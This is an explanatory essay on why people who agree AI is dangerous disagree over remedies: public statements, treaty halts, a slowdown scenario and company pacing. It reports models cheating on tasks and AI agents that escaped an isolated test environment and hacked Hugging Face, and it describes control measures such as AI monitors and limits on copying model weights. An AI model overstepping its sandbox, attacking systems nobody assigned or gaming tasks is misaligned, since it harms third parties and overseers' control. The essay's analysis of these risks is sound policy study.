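# Disagreement over remedies among people who accept that AI is dangerous

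## Agreement on the danger, disagreement on the remedy

Many scientists who study artificial intelligence (AI), and some executives who sell it, believe that more advanced versions could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, but they disagree about what to do. Some want governments to stop the work by treaty. Others want careful companies to continue more slowly, or favour inspections, controls on computer chips, or publishing the technology so that no single owner controls it. Their disagreement raises the question of whether people can agree that something may kill them and still do little about it because they cannot settle on a response.

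### Two claims and five remedies

People who agree that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm can still disagree about whether governments should license AI companies, because licensing is justified only if it would reduce the danger enough to justify its drawbacks. A *hazard consensus* is agreement that the danger is real, whatever people think of any proposed response. A *remedy* is a course of action meant to reduce the danger, such as a treaty, a law, a company policy or a limit on hardware.

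The choice of remedy depends on more than how dangerous people think AI is. Suppose two engineers both put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, but each considers the other's plan reckless. One expects a rival country to build the technology regardless, so she wants the most careful company to build it first. The other thinks nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so he takes little comfort in a careful company getting there first.

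A better-known dispute is between people who worry mainly about present social harms, such as bias and inequality, and people who worry mainly about losing control of future systems. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the main difference between those groups is arguably how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. That dispute is about the danger itself, not the remedies discussed here.

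The most serious fears concern *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Such a system would be hard to correct if its aims were wrong, so much safety research goes into *alignment*, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Some researchers also expect *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This might leave people little time to notice a mistake. The organisations closest to these developments are the *frontier companies*, which train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

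The proposed remedies fall into five families:

- A *halt* is a stop to the development of more capable AI, whether temporary, conditional or permanent, and its supporters mostly want it by treaty, because in a *unilateral stop* one company or country quits without waiting for others to join.
- Safety-focused companies could stay at the frontier and practise *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.
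- Governments could demand licences, audits and compliance with safety laws, perhaps with the help of *embedded evaluators*, outside inspectors who have lasting, employee-like access to a company.
- Governments could also limit *compute*, the computing power that goes into training or running AI, counted in arithmetic operations.
- Developers could adopt *open weights*, publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it, or they could keep the parameters restricted, and each policy has defenders who fear AI.

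Many people favour more than one of these remedies. Conflicts arise when one remedy interferes with another, as a halt does with the plan to stay at the frontier in order to make it safer.

### Three public statements

Three open statements, two from 2023 and one from 2025, differ in how much they propose as a remedy, so comparing them gives a rough measure of how far agreement on the danger extends.

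The earliest is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter. The institute, a non-profit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, asked every AI laboratory to begin an immediate pause of at least six months in training any system "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. The letter also proposed many other remedies, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, audits, and liability for harm. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed in the first days, and the institute now lists 31,810 names.

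Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories declare that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they propose no remedy. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed, including the chief executives of three frontier companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

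The statement deliberately left out a remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that it was kept brief to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or about the steps to prevent them. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," Hendrycks said, because that "dilutes the message". He evidently expected that fewer people would sign if it proposed a remedy, and Altman's conduct supports that view. Altman had not signed the pause letter, complaining that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the 22-word sentence he did sign hardly contains more nuance. But even a vague request to stop work may harm a company in a way that a vague expression of concern does not. Altman also had remedies of his own. That same month he supported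 government licences for makers of the largest models and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, again proposed a remedy. Published on 22 October 2025, it called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the institute's list of open letters now gives 134,015 signatures. The signatories include eight Nobel laureates, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and American political figures from both the right (Steve Bannon) and the Democratic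 side (Susan Rice).

Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, reports offering the statement to the chief executives of all the US frontier companies, none of whom signed. Tegmark concludes that the statement separates people who would race to superintelligence safely from people who would not race at all.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, signed all three statements; Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records the first. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes rejecting the pause letter as deeply flawed but signing the other two. Mowshowitz accepted a prohibition on superintelligence but not an immediate pause on the next generation of models, so even people who will endorse some form of halt do not all endorse the same one.

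### What a signature can and cannot prove

The lists firmly establish that people can say publicly that AI may cause human extinction and still decline to support a given remedy, as some of the most powerful people in the industry have done. They are much weaker evidence of why anyone declined.

Some people did refuse to sign because they disagreed with the remedy, though their objections differed in ways the signature list does not record. In the discussion under Tegmark's post, an OpenAI researcher who wants thoughtful regulation called the 2025 statement "vague, hard to operationalize" and predicted that a prohibition would drive companies or nations to develop AI in secret, which the researcher thinks would be terrible for safety. Another participant had signed the extinction statement and would gladly have signed the 2025 one if it had ended after the condition about scientific consensus.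 This participant objected to also requiring public buy-in, arguing that the public has opposed good things before, such as seatbelt laws. A third wanted ambitious global coordination, along with safety work in case it failed, but thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop unilaterally.

The complaint about vagueness concerns the substance of the prohibition as well as its wording. Mowshowitz recounts an exchange in which the policy analyst Dean Ball argued to the statement's defenders that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take a global body with enormous power. Tegmark answered that reformers rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander likewise defended a statement of intent as a first step, with specific plans to come later. Their reply works if the people who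 share the intent would also accept some version of the plan. Ball's point is that many of them might not once they saw it, and the number of signatures cannot show which side is right.

Fear and self-interest can also affect who signs. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark that he would sign if it would not affect his career. The OpenAI researcher assured colleagues that they would suffer no harm, but others replied that nobody could promise that about the future. Tegmark suggested that worried employees pledge to sign if some number of their colleagues did too. Chief executives have a commercial reason not to sign, since a prohibition would forbid what several of their companies are trying to build. That motive matters, but a commercial interest in a conclusion does not show that someone holds it insincerely. Executives may also have a commercial reason to sign. *Don't slip into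 binary thinking about AI* observes that talk of extinction may help companies recruit, attract investment and shape regulation, so an executive's signature is not purely evidence of alarm.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they wrote to 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter, and many worried more about misinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and one hoped that the letter would give companies "some cover"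 for being cautious. The sample is small and self-selected, but it is enough to show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean believing in the remedy, or even in the most extreme version of the danger.

The totals, 350 and 134,015, are also hard to compare. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact and gathered mostly experts and public figures, while the 2025 count includes members of the public and 5,000 names from a separate petition. The difference therefore doesn't show that prohibition is more popular than concern. More than two years also separate the two texts. Mowshowitz thinks that many people have become less serious about AI risk since 2023, and he wants the original signatories to be asked to reaffirm their statement. If some of them would now refuse, their absence in 2025 reflects a weaker belief in the danger and has little to do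 with remedies.

### The fire alarm and its rival

Both later statements were meant to "create common knowledge", according to their preambles. In 2023 this meant knowledge of how many experts took the severe risks seriously, and in 2025 of how many opposed a rush to superintelligence. In the technical sense, a fact is *common knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A fact that everyone knows privately may not be common knowledge, because they may not know that the others know it.

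Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known argument that this failure explains inaction on AI. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did not react or report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students seated with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while checking on the others, who are doing the same.

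Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people to leave because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so walking out is no longer embarrassing. It does this even though it is not good evidence of fire, and smoke under a door is better. He predicts that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, will have no such alarm. He expects every sign of its approach to be open to dispute, as the signs of powered flight and nuclear energy were, so people who wait until worrying is socially acceptable will wait until it is too late.

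Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubts the account of alarms. In *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace 2021), she collects cases in which people sat through ringing alarms, including a rerun of the smoke experiment, and argues that concern usually builds gradually, through accumulating evidence and a few people willing to risk embarrassment. A commenter on the essay replied that the rarity of real alarms is the problem. Grace also suggests that if alarms do work through common knowledge, what people most plausibly come to know is that the risk is high enough *that you should leave*. An alarm in a building comes with a remedy, so the occupants don't need to debate whether to evacuate, fight the fire or seal the doors.

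Yudkowsky's essay also combines agreement on the danger with agreement on the remedy. Near the end, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth shares their estimate of when the technology will arrive, and also that "everyone believed it was right and proper to carry out policy P". If acting would then feel quite different, Yudkowsky says, their hesitation was never really about timing. But the fear of looking foolish explains only why people might hide their alarm, not how they would come to favour the same policy.

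Disagreement over remedies is a rival explanation for the failure to act. People could know that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, know that others know it, and so on, and still fail to act because some want a treaty, some want licences and some want their own company to stay ahead. After May 2023 no head of a frontier company could easily think he was alone in his worry, since three of them had signed the same one-sentence statement, yet their companies went on competing. This suggests that disagreement over remedies matters, but commercial interest would explain it equally well, and 350 signatures fall far short of common knowledge among voters and legislators.

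The explanations predict different responses to a shock that everybody sees. If the main obstacle is missing common knowledge, the shock should lead people to take action they had been holding back. If the obstacle is disagreement over remedies, it should produce wide agreement that something is wrong, followed by a fight over what to do. The AI incidents of 2026 in the United States offer a first chance to see which happens.

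## The case for halting development by treaty

A halt by treaty would require more of governments than any other remedy for AI risk. Its supporters think it is necessary because making superintelligence safe may take many years, and no company or country has a large enough lead to take that long without being overtaken.

### Why supporters want everyone to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, sets out the case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An automated training process, rather than a programmer, shapes an AI model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to know why the model made a particular choice. In 2025 developers could not reliably stop users from tricking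 models into giving forbidden answers, or stop models from cheating on their tasks. Scher and colleagues infer from this that developers are not on course to align a superintelligence, a much harder problem in which one failure might leave nobody able to try again.

The argument does not require certainty about the danger. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people, such as those in nuclear power.

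According to estimates from 2025, if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody restrained the rest of the world, catching up would probably take a couple of years. The argument for a treaty holds as long as solving alignment takes longer than the leader's advantage lasts, even if these estimates are imprecise.

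Scher and colleagues also reject waiting for clearer danger before halting development. Nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and once one exists, governments must control its use as well as its training. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places and become harder to count. MIRI's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how such developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to.

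The ability to halt AI development has wider support than a halt itself. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, supports part of the case for halting by treaty. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he says that if people admit humanity might survive only by slowing down, yet oppose slowing down, their plan in those scenarios amounts to dying. His main conclusion is that the world should be able to stop if the evidence demands it, and he calls creating this ability "building the brakes". MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction* likewise puts the legal and technical means of stopping, an "Off Switch", before the halt itself. Anthropic has also called for the world to have an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

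### Permanent, conditional and temporary halts

Some proposals come close to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Carlsmith cites Anthony Aguirre, who would build more limited tools instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith thinks that renouncing superintelligence for ever would be a serious mistake, and that no government could enforce the decision for ever anyway.

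A conditional halt lasts until someone shows that it is safe to continue. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* and MIRI's draft treaty both call for this kind of halt. Others want a slowdown with a planned end, in which governments let AI improve under a shared limit and aim to build superintelligence by an approximate date.

How long a halt should last, and what it should allow, depends partly on who is supposed to solve alignment during it. If human researchers must do it, they may need decades. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares doubt that even the best researchers are clever enough, and want to enhance human intelligence first, which Carlsmith expects would take more than a decade. If AI systems can safely do much of the research, a few years might be enough, but the halt would have to allow systems capable of doing it. Carlsmith prefers this route. He wants developers to earn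 permission for each new level of capability, because he doubts that one long pause would be enough.

### Plan A: a slowdown until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and the slowdown ends well. The project calls the scenario Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explained the steps on his blog.

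The essential parties are the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes a scenario in which several alarming AI releases in the late 2020s convince an American president that the AI race has left the government unable to control events. The president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so it would be better off with an enforced tie. Other countries later join as observers with little say, in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

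Neither government trusts the other, so the project tries to design a deal that works even if both want to cheat. The two governments would first take joint control of new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and the governments could trace many of the rest through manufacturers' sales records. The project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed sites, where the other side's auditors would install monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop.

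Companies may train AI only at these sites, and only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. Below the ceiling, they can still compete and sell products. The early part of Plan A is thus a form of pacing, but the plan halts development in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the most brilliant humans. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment.

The project relies on *control*, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to, so it does not assume that the systems are trustworthy. Connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model's parameters over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the systems do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the capability ceiling stays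 below that level.

The restriction ends when researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, which the scenario places around 2040. Governments then give the AIs final authority over a few matters, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. The AIs start work on superintelligence soon afterwards. Alexander says that this timing suits the story, and that the AIs should have until 2100 if they need it.

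The project wants the halt to have a planned end because it doubts that a halt could last. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China might also hide the 1.5% of chips that are unaccounted for and, after a little over a decade, build an AI powerful enough to dominate its rival. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers may eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI, and then inspectors could not find every attempt.

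### The draft treaty: a halt with no end date

The scenario also includes a short sketch of a stricter alternative, Plan S, which one reader took to be an attempt to gain more than 25 years. When discussing its proposal, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious option that "might even be better than Plan A". Scher and colleagues offer a detailed treaty text for this stricter kind of halt, and Kokotajlo and others commented on their drafts.

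The treaty also requires the United States and China to agree first. They form an executive council that can admit other powers, and they press almost every other country to join the treaty by offering security and access to AI or, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. Scher and colleagues think near-universal membership matters more than in Plan A, because a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

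The draft treaty bars members from building superintelligence or doing anything that materially advances towards it. It prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models needed in 2025, and requires official approval for runs above 10^22. It also bans some research, because better algorithms would let developers get more from the same chips. People could still use existing AI and develop specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

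Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside a monitored site. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for breaches of the treaty by tracing chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and informants. *Article VII*, a related text on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists ways to check what the chips are doing, including tamper-proof cameras and rerunning declared work at an inspector's own facility. Research is harder to observe. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing the relevant scientists, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and protecting those who report violations. If a member kept violating the treaty, the others could move from sanctions to disrupting the project by other means.

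The draft sets no end date. Possible conditions for lifting the halt include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. Scher and colleagues accept that this might take decades. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not exist, so they propose starting with transparency and measures to build trust.

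The proposed treaty has partial precedents. Its preamble follows that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, governments banned a weapon before anyone had used it widely. But the speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, cautioned that such cases show only that governments have done similar things, not that this treaty would be normal or easy.

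The plans differ most over using AI to align AI. Plan A depends on it, whereas Scher and colleagues call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. The project's members reply that careful control can get useful work even from systems nobody fully trusts. They also doubt that a longer halt would achieve much more. When a reader suggested using the time to raise human intelligence, a member answered that raising it across the population would almost certainly take more than 30 years.

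### Would rivals join and comply?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worried in 2023 that a partial pause could favour the least careful developers, because only the careful ones would join. Supporters of a treaty reply that this is a reason to include everyone. In *Open Thread 427*, Alexander complains that critics keep assuming a pause must be unilateral and so never reach the better objections. Some people also defend a unilateral stop, including Irving (2026) in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, but the case for a treaty doesn't depend on it.

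Even a treaty that includes everyone may fail if each member has a reason to cheat. Carlsmith argues that this incentive may be weaker than it looks. In his example, two countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. The chance of extinction is 50% if our country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival races, racing looks sensible, since winning would mean a lower risk and a better world order for us. If the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so our chance of survival falls from 90% to 50%. Counting extinction as worth nothing, we would then gain from racing only if a world led by our country were worth more than 1.8 times as much as a shared one.

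Anyone who values the two worlds more equally than that does best to match whatever the rival does, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. It offers more hope of cooperation than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting regardless of what the other does. But expectations matter a great deal, because a government that assumes its rival will cheat has a reason to cheat as well.

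Carlsmith's example assumes that both governments believe in the danger. A government that does not will race whatever its rival does, a point Carlsmith credits to Karnofsky. Governments that do believe in it still have to agree on terms. According to the newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, concessions that Washington would probably reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. This is a serious objection, because better inspections would not settle how the two governments divide the gains.

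Inspecting large data centres looks feasible. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, with serious investment, governments could learn to verify rules for these centres within a few years. Algorithms are harder to deal with, because improvements reduce the computing power a secret project needs. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the computing power of a leader that had halted development would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

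By the same arithmetic, a project with 1.5% of the leader's power would need about four years to match today's best model. The AI Futures Project estimates that China's hidden chips would take more than a decade to give it a decisive advantage. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things, but the more optimistic one evidently depends on greatly slowing algorithmic progress. Carlsmith also expects a halt to slow that progress. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

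Plan A would make research public so that nobody can hide a breakthrough. A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion instead wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge, arguing that an efficient enough algorithm could produce a superintelligence on modest hardware. The project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret.

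### Power, rivals and the cost of waiting

Any organisation powerful enough to stop AI everywhere could abuse that power. Carlsmith thinks this danger is manageable within one country, because a regulator can approve or forbid a product without owning it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. A neutral regulator is harder to find between countries. Inspectors would need to see a developer's secrets to decide whether its next system was safe, and some of them might pass those secrets to a rival government. Sharing all the secrets, or combining the national efforts into one project, would avoid that problem but concentrate control over AI. Carlsmith also worries about how much surveillance it would take to stop secret research.

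Scher and colleagues reply that development without a treaty concentrates power even more, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting the inspectors' authority and dividing it among several countries. Carlsmith agrees that unrestrained development risks concentrating power, but doesn't conclude that every form of restraint would reduce that risk.

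A halt also gives authoritarian rivals time to catch up, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would surrender the American lead. Building a superintelligence first is worthless if nobody could control it. But if somebody might be able to, any assessment of a halt should include the possibility of permanent dictatorship, which Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to consider.

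Delay also postpones the benefits of a safe superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today. Some of them die every year, and a safe superintelligence might have saved them. Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than their risk of dying that year. On this reasoning, how fast safety improves matters more than how large the danger is. Bostrom concludes that people alive today should accept a delay of at most a few years once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

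Carlsmith thinks the calculation allows more delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending disaster from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, at 0.1%. Each year of delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the danger from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, where the lower figure is for people who care mostly about future generations. He finds it easy to believe that research could achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. This is a judgement, because nobody has measured how fast alignment research reduces the danger.

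The AI Futures Project answers the objection about lost benefits by saying that its slowdown would not feel slow. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Those gains come from enormous numbers of very capable AIs. The draft treaty would stop development well before AI became that capable or widespread, so the objection is stronger against the treaty.

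### Would a halt end too soon, or never?

A halt that collapsed might leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of rapid AI progress, calls the problem "dry tinder". Plan A lets countries accumulate enormous computing power while holding AI below its potential. If the deal broke down, they could use all of it at once, and AI might improve much faster than it would have without the plan. *Plan A by AI 2040* includes the reply that a faster race is not necessarily much more dangerous, since by then researchers might know more about alignment. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan would also give each side the means to destroy the other's computers. That might deter a government from leaving the deal, but it would also make any breakdown more likely to turn violent.

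The draft treaty has a milder form of this problem, because it leaves existing chips in use. Scher and colleagues concede that a country might use them to break out of the treaty quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time a breakout takes to a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

Other critics fear that a halt would become permanent. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy thinks that recent progress depends on a surge of investment, and that a pause would scare investors away and make restarting difficult whatever governments decided. This argument is weaker against Plan A, under which companies keep investing, than against a full stop. Even for a full stop, it suggests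 a long delay more than a permanent halt, since chips would keep improving, though more slowly.

Politics could also keep a halt in place. Many countries have banned human cloning without saying what would end the ban. A treaty that requires consensus before development resumes gives a minority of doubters great influence. Carlsmith warns against requiring anything like formal proof of safety, because other dangers accumulate while the world waits. Fixed review dates would make an indefinite halt less likely, though a government might then resume development before it was safe.

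In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks the fear of a permanent halt is badly out of proportion. She compares it to refusing to let someone put out the fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people won't forget about it and will be as able to choose it later as they are now. This is a persuasive argument that people would still want to restart, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about investment or the possibility that a minority could block a restart that most people wanted.

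Grace applies similar reasoning to over-regulation. She thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding overly strict rules, and she expects that badly designed rules would usually just slow development by accident. Anyone who shares her estimate of the danger could easily accept her conclusion if rules failed only in that way, but Carlsmith's essay lists other ways, including causing a political backlash that makes later safety laws harder to pass and giving a dictatorship the lead in AI. A government that made those mistakes might not slow AI at all.

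## The case for safety-focused companies that build at a slower pace

Some of the people who most fear advanced AI work at the companies that build it. They argue that other developers will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part, and that everyone is safer if at least one leading developer is careful. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is the best-known company of this kind. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that care was no longer enough and that the industry also had to slow down.

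### Why someone who fears AI might build it

Amodei explains the thinking behind the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to throwing dice, where the odds are fixed. If many organisations can build powerful AI, one that refuses to take part leaves these safety choices to the others.

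A frontier company can also do safety research on the strongest models. Amodei thinks this matters so much that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His argument is weaker against a halt now than in 2023, because researchers could keep studying existing models while nobody built stronger ones.

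A safety-focused company can use its models to defend against AI that others build carelessly, and its risk analyses can help the public oversee the industry. Governments also have some reason to listen when a company with first-hand knowledge asks for rules that would restrict its own business, though they may also suspect its motives. Amodei says Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

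His central claim is that the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. For that to be true, the good done by the company's research, example and advice must outweigh the harm of adding another strong competitor. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so the evidence either way is indirect.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls a careful company's influence on its rivals the "race to the top". He says this means getting companies to compete on safety, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. Many of the people Anthropic has hired chose it because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks those who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.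 Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but is a little wary of it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he suggests that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care. A bigger limit is probably how much a company will sacrifice to recruit people. It might publish a risk report to attract a few good researchers, but it is much less likely to give up months of progress for them.

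Amodei also admits to "a real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz argues from this concession that Anthropic has less need to be first, since it could raise standards from second place. He also thinks that even the best current standards are badly inadequate.

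### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best test of whether rivals copy good practices. Such a policy names dangerous capabilities in advance and specifies the safeguards a company must have before it trains or releases a model with them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted their own versions, and by early 2025 more than 16 companies had committed to safety and security plans. This is evidence for the race to the top, although Anthropic's example was not the only cause, because governments were also pressing for such plans.

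In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how the leading companies' policies came to include firm commitments to halt work or withhold a model. But Anthropic also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without the required ones.

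The reason for such a clause is that Anthropic's restraint prevents less harm once a rival has released an equally dangerous model. But if every company adopted the clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. Mengesha approves of companies stating openly how they will respond to one another, but calls this rule a relaxation of commitments.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did and separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That leaves the decision to the company's general judgement, whereas the 2023 promise tied it to particular capabilities and safeguards.

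Mengesha expects companies to resist precise commitments because a company that slows down bears most of the burden while everyone shares the benefit, and because vague plans leave companies more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, stating what would make them act and what they would do. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised. The registry could reassure each company that others would respond to the same danger, which one company's own policy cannot do.

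### The first essay: three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first is that the beginnings of recursive self-improvement had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. The second is that OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing the agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when they escaped their isolated environment and attacked systems nobody had told them to target.

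The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He would let training continue, but he wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

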